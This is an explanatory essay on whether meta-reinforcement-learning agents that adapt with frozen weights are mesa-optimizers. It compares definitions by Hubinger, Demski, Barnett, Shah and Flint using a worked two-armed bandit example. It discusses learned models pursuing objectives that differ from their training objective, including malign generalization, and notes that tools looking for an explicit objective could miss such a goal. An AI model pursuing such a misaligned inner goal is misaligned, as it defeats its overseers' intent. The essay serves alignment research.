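# Whether meta-reinforcement-learning agents count as mesa-optimizers

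## What these agents do and what "mesa-optimizer" means

Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) is a family of machine-learning methods that train one agent on many related tasks so that it can quickly learn a new task of the same kind. In one common version, the agent's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed after training, and the agent uses memory alone to improve its score on an unfamiliar task as it gains experience. This is usually called in-context adaptation.

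Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced the term "mesa-optimizer" in the AI safety paper *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. It refers to a trained model that searches among possible actions or plans for those that score well on an objective it represents internally. They worried that this objective might differ from the one the designers trained the model on, in which case the model could competently pursue the wrong thing. If an agent keeps improving while its weights are frozen, this suggests that it may be a mesa-optimizer, but it might instead be using good responses learned during training, without any search. The two cases can look alike from the outside.

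### Learning one task and learning many

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by reward. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action, and the environment sends back a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into an action (or into probabilities over actions). An episode is one run from a starting state to an end. The return is the total reward over the run, usually with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ for each step of delay. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected return,

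$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right].$$

Under partial observability, the agent can't see everything that bears on its choice, so its policy has to use the past. A card player who sees only her own hand, for example, has to remember what the others have played. Meta-RL problems are always partially observable, even when nothing within a single task is hidden, because the agent isn't told which task it is in. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) treats the identity of the task as part of a hidden state. The agent sees the visible part of the state, its last action and the last reward, and it has to act on the history of these or on a summary that loses nothing relevant (a "belief state").

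Two 2016 papers set the pattern for agents that do this with a memory. One of them, *RL$^2$* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016), used a recurrent neural network, which passes a set of activations, called its hidden state, from each step to the next.

1. The experimenter draws a task at random from the task distribution, the family of training tasks with their probabilities, and clears the hidden state.
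2. The agent plays several episodes of that one task. Duan and colleagues call the series a trial. At every step the network receives the current state, its previous action, the reward that followed and a flag that marks the end of an episode.
3. The hidden state carries over from one episode to the next. The experimenter clears it only when the trial ends and a new task begins.
4. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the weights so as to raise the total reward over whole trials.

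In symbols, the hidden state $\phi_t$ follows the rule

$$\phi_t = f_\theta(s_t, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1}, \phi_{t-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $s_t$ for the current state, and $a_{t-1}$ and $r_{t-1}$ for the last action and reward. During training both $\theta$ and $\phi$ change, $\theta$ slowly across thousands of tasks and $\phi$ at every step. After training $\theta$ is frozen and only $\phi$ moves.

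Because step 4 judges the weights on the whole trial, an episode spent exploring can be worthwhile if it leads to more reward in later episodes. One of the tasks in the paper is a maze whose walls and target stay fixed throughout a trial. The best strategy is to explore efficiently in the first episode and walk more or less straight to the target in the second. Nobody has to program the exploration, because weights that produce it get more reward.

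Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, arrived at much the same set-up, though they use "episode" for everything that happens in one task and, in their bandit experiments, "trial" for a single choice. Duan and colleagues describe the weights as encoding a "fast" reinforcement learning algorithm and the activations as storing that algorithm's current state. According to Wang and colleagues, the recurrent dynamics come to implement a second reinforcement learning procedure that is quite separate from the one that trained the weights and has its own way of exploring and its own effective learning rate.

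Duan and colleagues give a reason to expect something like this. The task changes from trial to trial, and different tasks call for different strategies, so an agent that does well must act on its belief about which task it faces. To do this, it must use past actions and rewards to adjust its strategy. The argument seems to show that the network has to use its history, but not how it gets from that history to an action.

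### How well the early agents did

The cleanest results come from bandit problems. The agent faces a row of slot machines, or "arms", each with its own unknown chance of paying out, and has a fixed number of pulls. Each pull can earn money and gives information about that arm, and the hard part is balancing these two goals. Duan and colleagues drew each arm's chance of paying out uniformly between 0 and 1, trained their network on such problems, and averaged its winnings over 1,000 instances.

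With 5 arms and 100 pulls, the network won 78.7 times on average, compared with 49.9 for random pulling, 74.7 for Thompson sampling, and 78.3 for the Gittins index. Thompson sampling is a standard method that draws a plausible payout chance for each arm, given the results so far, and pulls the arm with the highest draw. The Gittins index gives the best possible play for an endless version of the game with discounted rewards. The network's small lead over Gittins does not mean that it beat optimal play, because the network was trained for exactly 100 pulls, while the index is designed for an endless game and the experimenters had to approximate it.

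On the hardest setting, with 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network got 438.9 wins, compared with 463.7 for the Gittins player. Duan and colleagues then trained the same architecture by supervised learning on a record of the Gittins player's games, and it performed as well as the Gittins player. So the network could represent the better strategy, but reinforcement learning had failed to find it.

Wang and colleagues trained a network on a task with two independent arms and 100 pulls per episode. After 20,000 training episodes, they set the learning rate to zero and tested it on 300 new episodes. The network lost less to bad pulls than Thompson sampling or UCB (a method that favours arms it has tried less often), but more than Gittins. These results average the best 5 of 100 randomly chosen training configurations, so they show what the method can achieve but give little indication of how a typical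 run performs. When the group removed the reward from the network's inputs and changed nothing else, performance dropped to chance, which is good evidence that the agent's improvement within a task depends on the rewards it has received there.

Beck and colleagues point out that the method doesn't require a recurrent network, since any policy that depends on the history would work. Much later work uses attention, the mechanism at the core of transformers, which looks up relevant items in a stored history by similarity. They report that attention seems to help agents with tasks outside the training distribution, and that self-attention may help with complex planning. But attention needs more memory and computation as the history grows, while a recurrent network needs the same amount at every step, so many systems keep only a fixed number of recent steps. Transformers can also be harder to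 train by reinforcement learning. The large ones that have succeeded in meta-RL relied on a curriculum of tasks and on distillation (training one network to copy another) to keep training stable.

MAML, the other classic design that Beck and colleagues describe, adapts differently. Training finds a good set of starting weights, and the agent then adapts to each new task by taking ordinary gradient steps on those weights. A MAML agent clearly optimizes at test time, because its designers wrote the optimizer in, whereas any optimizer in a memory-based agent would have to arise from training.

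### The definition

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, policies, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". A chess program that examines sequences of moves and picks the one leading to the best position is an optimizer by this definition. So is gradient descent, which searches through possible weights for a network and moves towards those with a lower error.

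On this definition, whether something is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs, so its input-output behaviour does not settle the question. Their example is a bottle cap, which reliably keeps water in a bottle but compares no options and has no represented goal. A designer optimized the cap by looking through possible designs for one that would hold water, but the cap itself does not optimize. They say the same of image classifiers, which have been trained to make few errors but do not, in general, search for anything when they label a picture.

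The base optimizer is the training process, usually some form of gradient descent, and the base objective is the criterion it uses, which in reinforcement learning is generally expected return. If the trained model is itself an optimizer, it is a mesa-optimizer, and the criterion its own search uses is the mesa-objective. A model that does not optimize has no mesa-objective, but it still has what Hubinger and colleagues call a behavioural objective, the goal an observer would infer from its behaviour alone. The term "mesa-optimizer" applies to the network as a whole when the algorithm it implements is an optimization algorithm, so there need not be a separate agent inside the network.

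The prefix "mesa" was chosen as the opposite of "meta". A meta-optimizer sits above the base optimizer, and its assigned task is to produce or tune something that optimizes, as when engineers train one system to improve the gradient descent of another. Mesa-optimization happens below the base optimizer, and the assigned task can be anything. A network trained only to get through mazes would be a mesa-optimizer if it turned out to plan its routes by search. The "meta" in "meta-reinforcement learning" therefore doesn't settle whether an agent is a mesa-optimizer. It describes the training set-up, which rewards the agent for adapting, while the definition of a mesa-optimizer concerns the algorithm that training produces.

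Hubinger and colleagues discuss the two papers of 2016 directly, in their section on related work. Meta-learning can be a case of meta-optimization, they write, but one can also attempt it by making use of mesa-optimization, and they cite both papers as examples. They are careful about whose claim this is. Wang and colleagues "claim to have produced" a network with its own optimization procedure, on the ground that it copes with very varied environments without retraining. Duan and colleagues likewise claim that their trained system is itself doing reinforcement learning. Their own verdict is that this line of work seems the closest of any existing research to producing mesa-optimizers. That falls short of saying that it had produced one. (A footnote earlier in the paper is less guarded, and cites Duan and colleagues among work that demonstrates that recurrent networks can learn optimization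 algorithms.)

The 2016 claim that these networks learn "a reinforcement learning procedure" does not exactly match the 2019 definition of an optimizer. Learning algorithms that search through possible parameters are optimizers by this definition. If a network's activations held a set of adjustable parameters, and the network improved them step by step against a represented measure of reward, it would qualify even without planning moves ahead. But "a reinforcement learning procedure" can also mean something much simpler. A program that counts wins and losses and pulls whichever arm the counts favour also learns from reward in the ordinary sense, yet it may do no meaningful search. Hubinger and colleagues concede that there is no general and precise definition of "optimizer", and later writers have disputed how strictly to read theirs.

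### Search at run time and search done in advance

The alternative to an internal search is called amortized optimization. Beren Millidge (2022), in *deconfusing direct vs amortised optimization*, contrasts it with direct optimization, in which a system computes the best response to each new situation on the spot. His standard example of direct optimization is Monte Carlo tree search, used in many game-playing programs, which builds a new tree of possible moves for every move it makes. In amortized optimization, the system learns a mapping from situations to good answers and then only evaluates that mapping. The term comes from accounting. Learning the mapping takes a lot of computation, but it happens once, and that computation is spread over all the later uses.

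For an agent with history $h$ and possible actions $a$, write $Q(h,a)$ for the reward it can expect from taking $a$ and then playing well. A direct optimizer works out

$$a^* = \arg\max_a Q(h,a)$$

each time it has to act. An amortized policy is a function $g_\theta(h)$ whose weights training has already set so that its output is close to $a^*$ on the histories that occur in training. To run it is to evaluate $g_\theta$. It need not contain a list of options, or any estimate of what each is worth.

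The supervised experiment of Duan and colleagues is close to a textbook case of amortization. The Gittins player computed an index for every arm at every pull, and its games provided histories paired with good answers. A second network learned to produce the answers from the histories. It matched the Gittins player's score, possibly without computing anything like an index. Most reinforcement learning has no such answers to copy and has to use indirect signals, but Millidge still counts model-free methods as amortized. These methods train a policy or a value estimate directly, without a model of the environment to plan with, and the 2016 agents were trained this way.

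That classifies the training but not the trained network. Millidge makes this point in a postscript, where he restates the question about mesa-optimizers as whether amortized training will sometimes create a direct optimizer inside the function it learns. This could happen because, for some problems, the best way to produce the right answer may be to solve the problem each time. He thinks the main constraint is architectural, since direct optimization typically needs many iterations, and he is reassured that current networks have a fixed-length forward pass and no recurrence. (Commenters under the post doubted that anyone knows what a direct optimizer requires.) Millidge's reassurance applies less to a recurrent meta-RL agent, whose hidden state lets it spread a computation over many steps. Hubinger and colleagues list this ability to save and reuse intermediate results among the features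 that favour mesa-optimization.

Mixtures are also possible, and they are common among engineered systems. AlphaGo uses a learned policy and learned value estimates to decide which branches of its search tree to explore. A trained network could in principle do something similar, making a good first guess and then checking a few alternatives.

Which of these should one expect training to produce? Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model. Suppose the environment comes in $N$ different instances, and each needs a completely distinct policy. The base optimizer has a budget $P$ of optimization power. It can spend the budget on tuning responses to each instance, or spend an amount $f(x)$ of it on building a model that can apply $x$ units of optimization by itself at run time. The best choice is then

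$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left[\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x\right].$$

As $N$ grows, the tuning is spread over more instances, so the first term shrinks while the second stays the same. Varied environments therefore favour run-time search. Meta-RL agents train on varied tasks by design, so they might be expected to become mesa-optimizers, but this depends largely on the assumption that every instance needs its own policy. A bandit problem has infinitely many instances, one for each setting of the arms, but a single rule from history to action can work well for all of them. Hubinger and colleagues themselves think that when a model takes far more computation to train than to run, it is generally favourable for training to do most of the optimization and produce a network of tuned heuristics.

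### Two pulls, worked out

A bandit with two arms and two pulls illustrates the contrast. The known arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.55. The unknown arm gives a reward of 1 with probability $p$, which is the same for both pulls and initially equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. The aim is to maximize the total reward.

The unknown arm wins on the first pull with probability 0.5, the average of all the values $p$ might have. A win makes high values of $p$ more likely. The chance of two wins in a row is $\int_0^1 p^2\,dp = 1/3$, so the chance of a second win given a first is $(1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3$. By the same reasoning, the chance of a win after a loss is $1/3$. Since the known arm wins with probability 0.55, the better choice for the second pull is the unknown arm after a win and the known arm after a loss.

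A planner that is new to this game can list the plans that differ in ways that matter, work out the value of each, and choose the best.

| Plan | Expected winnings |
|---|---|
| Known arm twice | 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10 |
| Known arm, then unknown arm | 0.55 + 0.50 = 1.05 |
| Unknown arm twice | 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.00 |
| Unknown arm, then known arm | 0.50 + 0.55 = 1.05 |
| Unknown arm; stay after a win, switch after a loss | 0.5 + 0.5·(2/3) + 0.5·0.55 = 1.108 |
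| Unknown arm; switch after a win, stay after a loss | 0.5 + 0.5·0.55 + 0.5·(1/3) = 0.942 |

Trying the unknown arm first is slightly better than any other plan. It lowers expected winnings by 0.05 on the first pull but raises them by a little over 0.058 on the second, which can use what the first revealed. If the known arm paid 5/9 (about 0.556), the two best plans would tie, and if it paid more, it would be better to stay with the known arm throughout. At 0.55, the margin is so small that someone comparing the two plans by their winnings alone would have to play each about 60,000 times before the difference reached two standard errors.

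The planner clearly fits the definition. It scores six options and picks the one with the highest score. If training had produced a network that went through these steps, the network would be a mesa-optimizer, and its mesa-objective would be expected winnings.

But the game can also be played from this table.

| Situation | Arm to pull |
|---|---|
| Start | Unknown |
| After a win | Unknown |
| After a loss | Known |

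The table acts exactly as the planner does in every possible situation. It even adapts, since its expected reward rises from 0.50 on the first pull to about 0.61 on the second without any change to its lines. But it doesn't contain the payout of 0.55, the values of the six plans, or any statement that the goal is to win. Whoever wrote the table did the arithmetic beforehand. Hubinger and colleagues write that a tabular model, which learns the right output for each input separately, "will never be a mesa-optimizer".

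Suppose someone trains a recurrent network on the same game, with a new value of $p$ in every trial, until it plays perfectly. Its hidden state only has to record whether the first pull won. The trained network might work like the table or like the planner, and it would make the same choices in this game either way.

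## Choosing the definition to judge by

The table and the planner make the same choices in the two-pull game, but only the planner is an optimizer under the definition that Hubinger and colleagues use. Other definitions classify such systems differently, and some disagreements over whether meta-RL agents are mesa-optimizers are about the definition rather than the agents. Applying each definition to mechanisms whose workings are fully known helps show what follows from accepting it.

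### Four ways to play the same game

The table and the planner are two such mechanisms, and two more lie between them. The first is a belief tracker. It counts the wins $w$ and losses $l$ on the unknown arm and works out the chance that the arm pays next time,

$$m = \frac{w+1}{w+l+2},$$

which is 1/2 at the start, 2/3 after a win and 1/3 after a loss. It pulls the unknown arm if $m$ is above a threshold that training has fixed. Thresholds of 0.45 for the first pull and 0.55 for the second give perfect play. The lower threshold on the first pull is the only trace left of the calculation that made exploring worthwhile.

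The other is a value learner, which keeps a score for each arm and pulls the arm with the higher score. The known arm's score stays at 0.55. The unknown arm's score $Q$ starts at 0.6, and after each pull of that arm it moves a third of the way towards the reward $r$:

$$Q \leftarrow Q + \tfrac{1}{3}(r - Q).$$

A win lifts the score from 0.6 to 0.73, so the learner stays with the unknown arm. A loss drops it to 0.40, so the learner switches. This is also perfect play. The initial 0.6 is too high as a prediction, since the arm wins only half the time, but the excess gets the learner to try it.

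All four mechanisms have expected winnings of 1.108. A trained network could implement any of them, or some blend.

### Search inside a controller

The strict definition requires an internal search and a represented objective that the search uses. In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Abram Demski objected that people use "optimization" for two different things and that this definition covers only one.

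He uses "selection" to mean what an optimization algorithm usually does. The algorithm constructs a candidate, evaluates it, and tries again, and only the final output matters. His example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which gets one flight and can't undo a path it has tried. Every adjustment affects both the result and the choices that remain. One can describe a selection process by the options and evaluations inside it, while a controller is defined more from the outside, by how well it does its job.

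Demski classes the multi-armed bandit as a control problem because every pull counts towards the winnings, so there are no free trials, even though pulling arms to see which pays resembles trying out candidates. Every agent in a bandit experiment therefore has a control task, but it is an open question whether the agent performs that task by selection. A chess program does, because it gets only one chance at each move in the real game but first tries out many moves in its own model.

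A guided missile is a less obvious case. Demski supposes (he isn't sure about real ones) that it tracks its target with a simple model of the world and computes its steering from formulas. It would then have a model and a represented target but no search, so it would have no "goal" under the strict definition. The belief tracker is much like this, since it has a model of the unknown arm and acts by formula.

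In 2020 Demski named three kinds of learned model. A mesa-searcher searches internally, and is the kind the strict definition covers. A mesa-controller steers towards some result without search, possibly using only thermostat-like heuristics. A mesa-learner has acquired a general-purpose learning algorithm.

In the comments on *Selection vs Control*, one of Hubinger's co-authors gave two reasons for restricting the term "optimizer" to systems that search. First, every trained agent in reinforcement learning acts as a controller, so a definition that included controllers would leave hardly any non-optimizers to compare with. Second, a system that selects will still pick an output that scores well on its objective when its input is very different from before, whereas a controller seems more likely to "just completely stop working". The co-author had fairly low confidence in the second reason,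 and added that a definition based purely on behaviour would be better, since the harm comes from behaviour, but that the authors had not managed to find one.

The bandit example partly supports the second reason. If the known arm pays 0.60 instead of 0.55, a planner given the new figure re-evaluates its plans and pulls the known arm twice, for expected winnings of 1.20. The table still starts with the unknown arm, so its expected winnings are 1.133.

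But search isn't necessary for this kind of flexibility. Write $k$ for the known arm's payout. For $k$ between 1/3 and 2/3, trying the unknown arm and switching after a loss is worth $5/6 + k/2$, while pulling the known arm twice is worth $2k$, so exploring is better if $k$ is below 5/9. A belief tracker that takes $k$ as an input can therefore follow a fixed rule: try the unknown arm first if $k < 5/9$, and on the second pull take it if $m > k$. This rule is optimal for every value of $k$, and the tracker can follow it without looking ahead or listing plans. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues say their ultimate concern is optimization towards a coherent but unsafe objective. They assume that search provides enough structure to expect coherent objectives, but they say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that.

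A commenter on Demski's essay went further and argued that people search only until they find the rule. For example, nobody tries out heating schedules for a hot tub, because no schedule beats turning the heater on when the water is too cold and off when it is too hot. Demski mostly agreed, but he disputed the suggestion that search is a sign of ignorance, since search works best where the model is very good, as in chess. He also pointed out a safety problem with missile-type controllers. They use little computation to make decisions, so limiting internal computation to prevent mesa-optimizers might not prevent these controllers.

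A co-author of the 2019 paper replied that pure controllers would probably be enough for simple tasks, but that as tasks get more complicated, it becomes harder to believe that a good policy contains no search. The co-author wasn't sure whether this held in practice. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five had no built-in search but did well at fairly complex video games (StarCraft II and Dota 2, respectively), and nobody knew whether they had learned to search in their recurrent activations.

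### Learning a task or recognizing one

The term mesa-learner concerns how an agent improves rather than how it chooses. Demski reserved it for a system whose learning algorithm can exploit very general regularities. A system that instead has a very good model of its training tasks and works out which one it is facing is doing "task location". A language model that sees a few worked sums in its prompt might be learning to add from them, or it might already be able to add and only be recognizing that the text calls for addition.

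Demski also used the example of a system that predicts the weather to show how one can gradually turn into the other. If rain always lasts exactly two days, the system learns this during training, and nobody would say that it learns anything afterwards. If rain becomes more likely the longer it has rained, the system's forecasts improve as a wet spell goes on, which looks a little like learning. If the pattern itself changes over time, with rain and sun alternating in some periods and coming in long runs in others, a good model has to detect the current pattern from recent days, and it begins to resemble a general-purpose learning algorithm.

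The planner does rather badly on this criterion. It searches, but it plans from a fixed assumption about the unknown arm and cannot detect that the assumption is wrong. So a system can be a mesa-searcher without being a mesa-learner. The belief tracker seems to be doing task location. The possible tasks are the values of $p$ between 0 and 1, and the tracker uses its counts to estimate where in that range the current task lies.

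The value learner seems more general, since its rule makes no use of the range from which payouts come or of the fact that they stay fixed. The difference is smaller than it looks, though. After the $n$th pull of the unknown arm, the belief tracker's estimate changes by

$$m \leftarrow m + \frac{r - m}{n+2}.$$

This is the value learner's update with a step that shrinks from 1/3 to 1/4, 1/5 and so on. After 98 pulls the step is down to 1/100. Shrinking steps are right for an arm that never changes, because each new result should count for less as the evidence builds up. If the arm's payout drifts, the value learner's constant step is better, since a few pulls are enough to move its score a long way. One mechanism fits the training tasks more closely and the other copes with more kinds of task, and all that separates their updates is how the step size behaves. (They also start from different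 values, 0.5 and 0.6.)

It therefore seems hard to say where task location ends and learning begins. The criterion still helps predict how an agent will adapt to tasks that differ from its training tasks, but it does not show whether the agent has a goal.

### Differences of degree

Some writers have concluded that the strict definition misclassifies some systems. Matthew Barnett's *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* (2019) starts with humans, whom Hubinger and colleagues present as mesa-optimizers produced by evolution. According to Barnett, a brain usually considers at most three or four alternatives when it makes a decision. Heuristics largely determine the outcome by selecting those alternatives, and he saw little reason to think that the brain compares even these few against an explicit objective. If he is right, humans don't meet the strict definition, even though they are the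 standard example of a mesa-optimizer.

Barnett's second argument is about danger. He imagines a feedforward network (one that passes information straight through, without memory) that learns to navigate a maze containing chests and keys, where going to the nearest key is a good way to get reward. It could follow a simple heuristic: stay along the wall until a key is in sight, then move towards it. This network does hardly any optimization, yet it would still go after keys in a maze where they were no longer useful. Barnett is concerned with "malign generalization", a term he took from Hjalmar Wijk, in which a system trained on one objective does something else in deployment that is worse than failing completely. His example shows that a system can keep pursuing a mistaken target without search, but it doesn't show an outcome that bad. When a commenter asked him for a realistic example, he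 had none ready and argued instead that humans are dangerous and are not mesa-optimizers.

Another commenter doubted that the human case helps him. An example with three prisoners illustrates the doubt. Alice does everything with a view to escaping. Carol reads, works and makes friends, and would leave only if she came across an open door. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and spends the remaining hour gathering information and planning a breakout. Bob resembles Carol as a person, but he is nearly as bad for the prison's security as Alice, because five layers of locks that would stop Carol will not stop someone who plans a way through all five at once. So a system can be a serious risk even if explicit search explains only a small part of its behaviour. The same is presumably true of a meta-RL agent that follows habits on most steps and plans on a few.

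Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, distinguished three levels of concern in the same discussion. At the most general level, a trained model generalizes badly. At the middle level, it generalizes badly in a way that makes sense to describe as pursuing a goal other than the one it was trained on. "Goal" here has the sense of Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which we attribute goals to a system because doing so predicts its behavior, whatever is going on inside it. At the most specific level, the model contains an explicit search algorithm, an explicit world model and an explicit utility function. Shah wanted people to worry about the middle level, but thought that readers of the 2019 paper tended to worry about the most specific one. He also preferred to describe learning as a spectrum.

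One of the paper's co-authors largely agreed. The co-author thought the paper had linked two claims, that agents are well described as optimizers and that their goals will in general differ from the reward used to train them. The co-author was happy to give up the first claim and keep the second.

In the bandit example, a graded view puts the fixed table near the bottom, the planner near the top, and the belief tracker and the value learner somewhere between. This suits real networks, which mix mechanisms, and it keeps cases like the key-seeker under consideration. But search and learning need separate grades, because an agent can do a lot of either without the other. Bob's case also shows that the share of behaviour that search explains is a poor guide to risk. Anyone who calls an agent "somewhat" a mesa-optimizer therefore has to say in which respect.

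### The agent together with its surroundings

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimizing system without reference to its internal mechanism. Such a system tends to evolve from a broad range of starting configurations towards a much smaller set of target configurations, even if something disturbs it along the way.

His first example is a short program that finds the square root of 2 by gradient descent. It starts from a guess $x$ and repeatedly adjusts $x$ to reduce $(x^2-2)^2$. If someone overwrites the current guess partway through, the next steps correct for the interference and, given time, the program still prints the same answer, which most software wouldn't do. A sealed chamber containing builders, materials and a blueprint passes the same test, because the builders replace any wall that an intruder removes. A capped bottle of water fails because water that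 someone has taken out does not return, and a satellite fails because it stays in its new orbit after a push.

The test needs a longer bandit game to be of much use, since two pulls leave no time to recover from an error. The target is the set of configurations in which the player has settled on the better arm. Suppose the unknown arm rarely pays and someone overwrites the value learner's score for it with 0.95. Two losses in a row bring the score down to 0.42, below the known arm's 0.55, and the learner goes back to the better arm. Now suppose the unknown arm nearly always pays and someone overwrites its score with 0.1. The learner switches to the known arm and never comes back, because it updates an arm's score only by pulling that arm. It therefore corrects scores that are too high but not scores that are too low. By Flint's standard, this is an optimizing system with limited robustness.

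The same experiment on a large table would have the same result if the table listed an action for every score the learner could have. Since the definition refers only to how the system evolves, it has to treat the two alike as long as the disturbance is to the stored score. (Damage to the table's own entries is a different matter.)

Flint holds that only the agent and the slot machines together can be an optimizing system. He argues that asking which part is "doing" the optimizing is generally a mistake, like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. A tree grows towards its full size and recovers from the loss of branches, but no part of it optimizes the rest. Some systems, such as a robot moving a vase, do divide fairly well into an engine and an object. Flint calls this property duality and treats it as a matter of degree. A network playing a bandit divides well in this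 sense, because one can replace it with another network. In reply to Flint, Shah suggested that an object solves a task if adding it to the task's environment makes the whole an optimizing system. This test can be applied to the agent itself, but all four mechanisms would pass it in a long game.

Flint's idea of retargetability comes closer to what the strict definition is meant to capture. A system is retargetable if a tiny change to it produces an equally robust system with a different target. If the planner picks the lowest-scoring plan instead of the highest, it plays as badly as possible, with expected winnings of 0.942. In the two-pull game, swapping the last two lines of the table has exactly the same effect, so the table is retargetable too. But a game with two unknown arms and 100 pulls needs a table of about 4.4 million lines, one for every combination of wins and losses that can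 come before a pull. To make that table play for losses, someone would have to work out most of the lines again, while the planner would still need only the one change.

The behavioural view is good for measuring how well an agent keeps reaching a result when things go wrong, and it can be applied to a network that nobody understands. But it is broad enough to count a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley as an optimizing system, if a weak one. It may also wrongly exclude a program that finds the minimum of a function by solving an equation in one step, as a commenter on Demski's essay noted, because the program makes no series of guesses that could be disturbed.

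### The four mechanisms compared

The table gives the verdict of each criterion, with Flint's applied to a long game. The entries under "degree" are rough judgements.

| Mechanism | Search with a represented objective | Selection inside the controller | General learning | Degree of goal-directed competence | Optimizing system, with the machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored table | No | No | No | Very low | Yes |
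| Belief tracker | No | No | No, it locates the task | Low to middling | Yes |
| Value learner | Borderline | No | Partly | Middling | Yes, but recovers from some errors only |
| Look-ahead planner | Yes | Yes | No, unless it also learns its model | High while its model holds | Yes |

The value learner is the hardest case to classify, and it matters because "a reinforcement learning procedure" inside a network could easily be one. There are two ways to argue that a value learner searches.

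The value learner compares two options and takes the one with the higher score, but that isn't enough to make it an optimizer. An image classifier also picks the label with the highest score, and it is not in general an optimizer by the strict definition. Barnett makes a similar point about his key-seeker, whose only real selection is taking the maximum of the network's final outputs. How the scores are computed also matters. TreeQN, an agent that Hubinger and colleagues give as an example of an optimizer by design, computes its value estimates by a tree search in an internal model, before the final comparison begins, whereas the value learner's scores come from a running average.

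The other argument is about the average itself. Learning algorithms that search through parameters count as optimizers, and the value learner's update is a step of gradient descent on the squared error $\tfrac{1}{2}(r-Q)^2$, with $Q$ as the parameter. Since $Q$ determines which arm the learner pulls, one could say that the learner searches a space of policies.

This seems to count too many programs as optimizers. In the bandit, the learner's choice depends only on whether $Q$ is above or below 0.55, so the space contains two policies. The belief tracker updates its estimate by the same rule with a shrinking step, so it would also be an optimizer, as would any program that keeps an average. Moreover, the updates reduce prediction error, so if they make the learner a mesa-optimizer, its mesa-objective is accurate prediction rather than winning.

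The second half of the strict definition is also hard to apply, because many of these agents keep some record of reward. A tally of past wins does not seem to be an objective. Someone who wanted to lose at the bandit would need the same tally but would use it to pick the worse arm, so the preference for winning is in the rule that uses the tally. An objective has to rank options that the agent hasn't yet taken, and the value learner's scores do. Its score of 0.6 for the unknown arm is 0.1 higher than that arm's chance of winning, but a mesa-objective can differ from the base objective, so the extra 0.1 could count as a preference for the unfamiliar, which makes this case borderline too.

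People also disagree about the word "explicitly". One commenter asked Barnett whether an objective encoded in the connections of a neural network would count. Barnett thought it would not, because he considers information explicit only if it is easy to extract. That reading would disqualify nearly any objective a trained network could have, because networks are hard to read. It seems better to require that the search use the objective, so that changing the objective changes which option the search selects.

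### Which criterion to use

No definition of optimization is generally accepted. Hubinger and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that this hampers formal verification, which can't check a network for dangerous optimization without a formal specification of it. *Defining optimization*, an undated page by researchers in agent foundations (the theory of what agents are), also reports that there is no accepted formal definition, and lists cases that cause trouble for any proposal. For example, an observer can declare that whatever outcome a system produced was its target. The page treats applying a definition as a separate problem from finding one, and also seeks practical methods, which might rely on approximations.

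The strict definition is still the best place to start when deciding whether a meta-RL agent is a mesa-optimizer. It is the only one of the five that requires both a search and an objective for the search to use, and the original worry was about an objective of that kind. If an agent meets the definition, its network contains an objective that could be wrong and that an investigator could try to find. However, nobody can apply the definition from behaviour alone, and it requires deciding what counts as search. A reasonable criterion is that the agent must evaluate options at run time, so choosing the largest of some stored numbers isn't enough. If an agent turns out to be a value learner, saying so is more informative than forcing a choice between calling it a mesa-optimizer and saying it isn't one.

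Deciding that an agent is not a mesa-optimizer doesn't show that it will behave as intended. In the discussion of Barnett's post, Shah warned that the choice of definition affects which remedies people try. Someone using the strict definition may develop tools to find the mesa-objective in a network's weights and check that it is correct. Barnett's key-seeker has no such objective, so these tools would detect no problem even though it would still head for the keys.

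## Whether adaptation shows internal optimization

The argument that meta-RL agents are mesa-optimizers starts from the undisputed observation that these agents get better at a task with experience, even when their weights are frozen. The full argument has five steps.

1. Meta-RL trains an agent on many different tasks.
2. When tasks vary a lot, training favours models that search for a good policy at run time over models that hold ready-made responses.
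3. Changes to the weights come too late to help an agent within a task, so an agent that improves there must be doing its own learning.
4. Ordinary reinforcement learning supplies everything that such inner learning needs, so it should be common.
5. An agent that does its own learning is searching among policies for ones that score well on an objective it represents.

If all five hold, meta-RL agents are mesa-optimizers. The claims about learning are largely right if "learning" means only that an agent's past results affect what it does next. But the last step requires a stronger sense of "learning", and adaptation alone doesn't show that an agent learns in that sense.

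### Varied tasks and run-time search

The claim that varied tasks favour search rests on a toy model from Hubinger and colleagues. In the model, training divides a budget $P$ between tuning a model's responses to $N$ instances of the environment and building a search procedure that supplies $x$ bits of optimization in each instance. One bit is enough to halve the set of policies still under consideration. Building the search procedure uses $f(x)$ of the budget, so $f(x)$ can be at most $P$, which should be roughly proportional to the number of training steps.

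Suppose $P = 1000$ and $f(x) = 10x^2$, so that each extra bit of search uses more of $P$ than the last. The total for each instance is then $(1000 - 10x^2)/N + x$, which is highest at $x^* = N/20$, as long as $f(x^*)$ does not exceed $P$.

| Instances $N$ | Search $x^*$ | Cost of building the search | Tuning per instance | Total per instance | Total with no search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 10 | 49.5 | 50.5 | 50 |
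| 100 | 5 | 250 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 200 | 10 | 1,000 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

With 20 instances, run-time search supplies 1 of the 50.5 bits and is hardly worth building. With 200, it supplies all 10 bits, and building it uses the whole training budget, so $x^*$ stays at 10 for any larger number of instances. The exact figures depend on the invented cost function, but for any cost function, increasing $N$ never reduces the optimal amount of search.

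Hubinger and colleagues describe this as a toy model with questionable assumptions. For example, it assumes that the effort needed to build a search procedure doesn't depend on the number of instances. The most important assumption for meta-RL is that every instance needs a completely distinct policy, because this is why the tuning budget must be divided by $N$.

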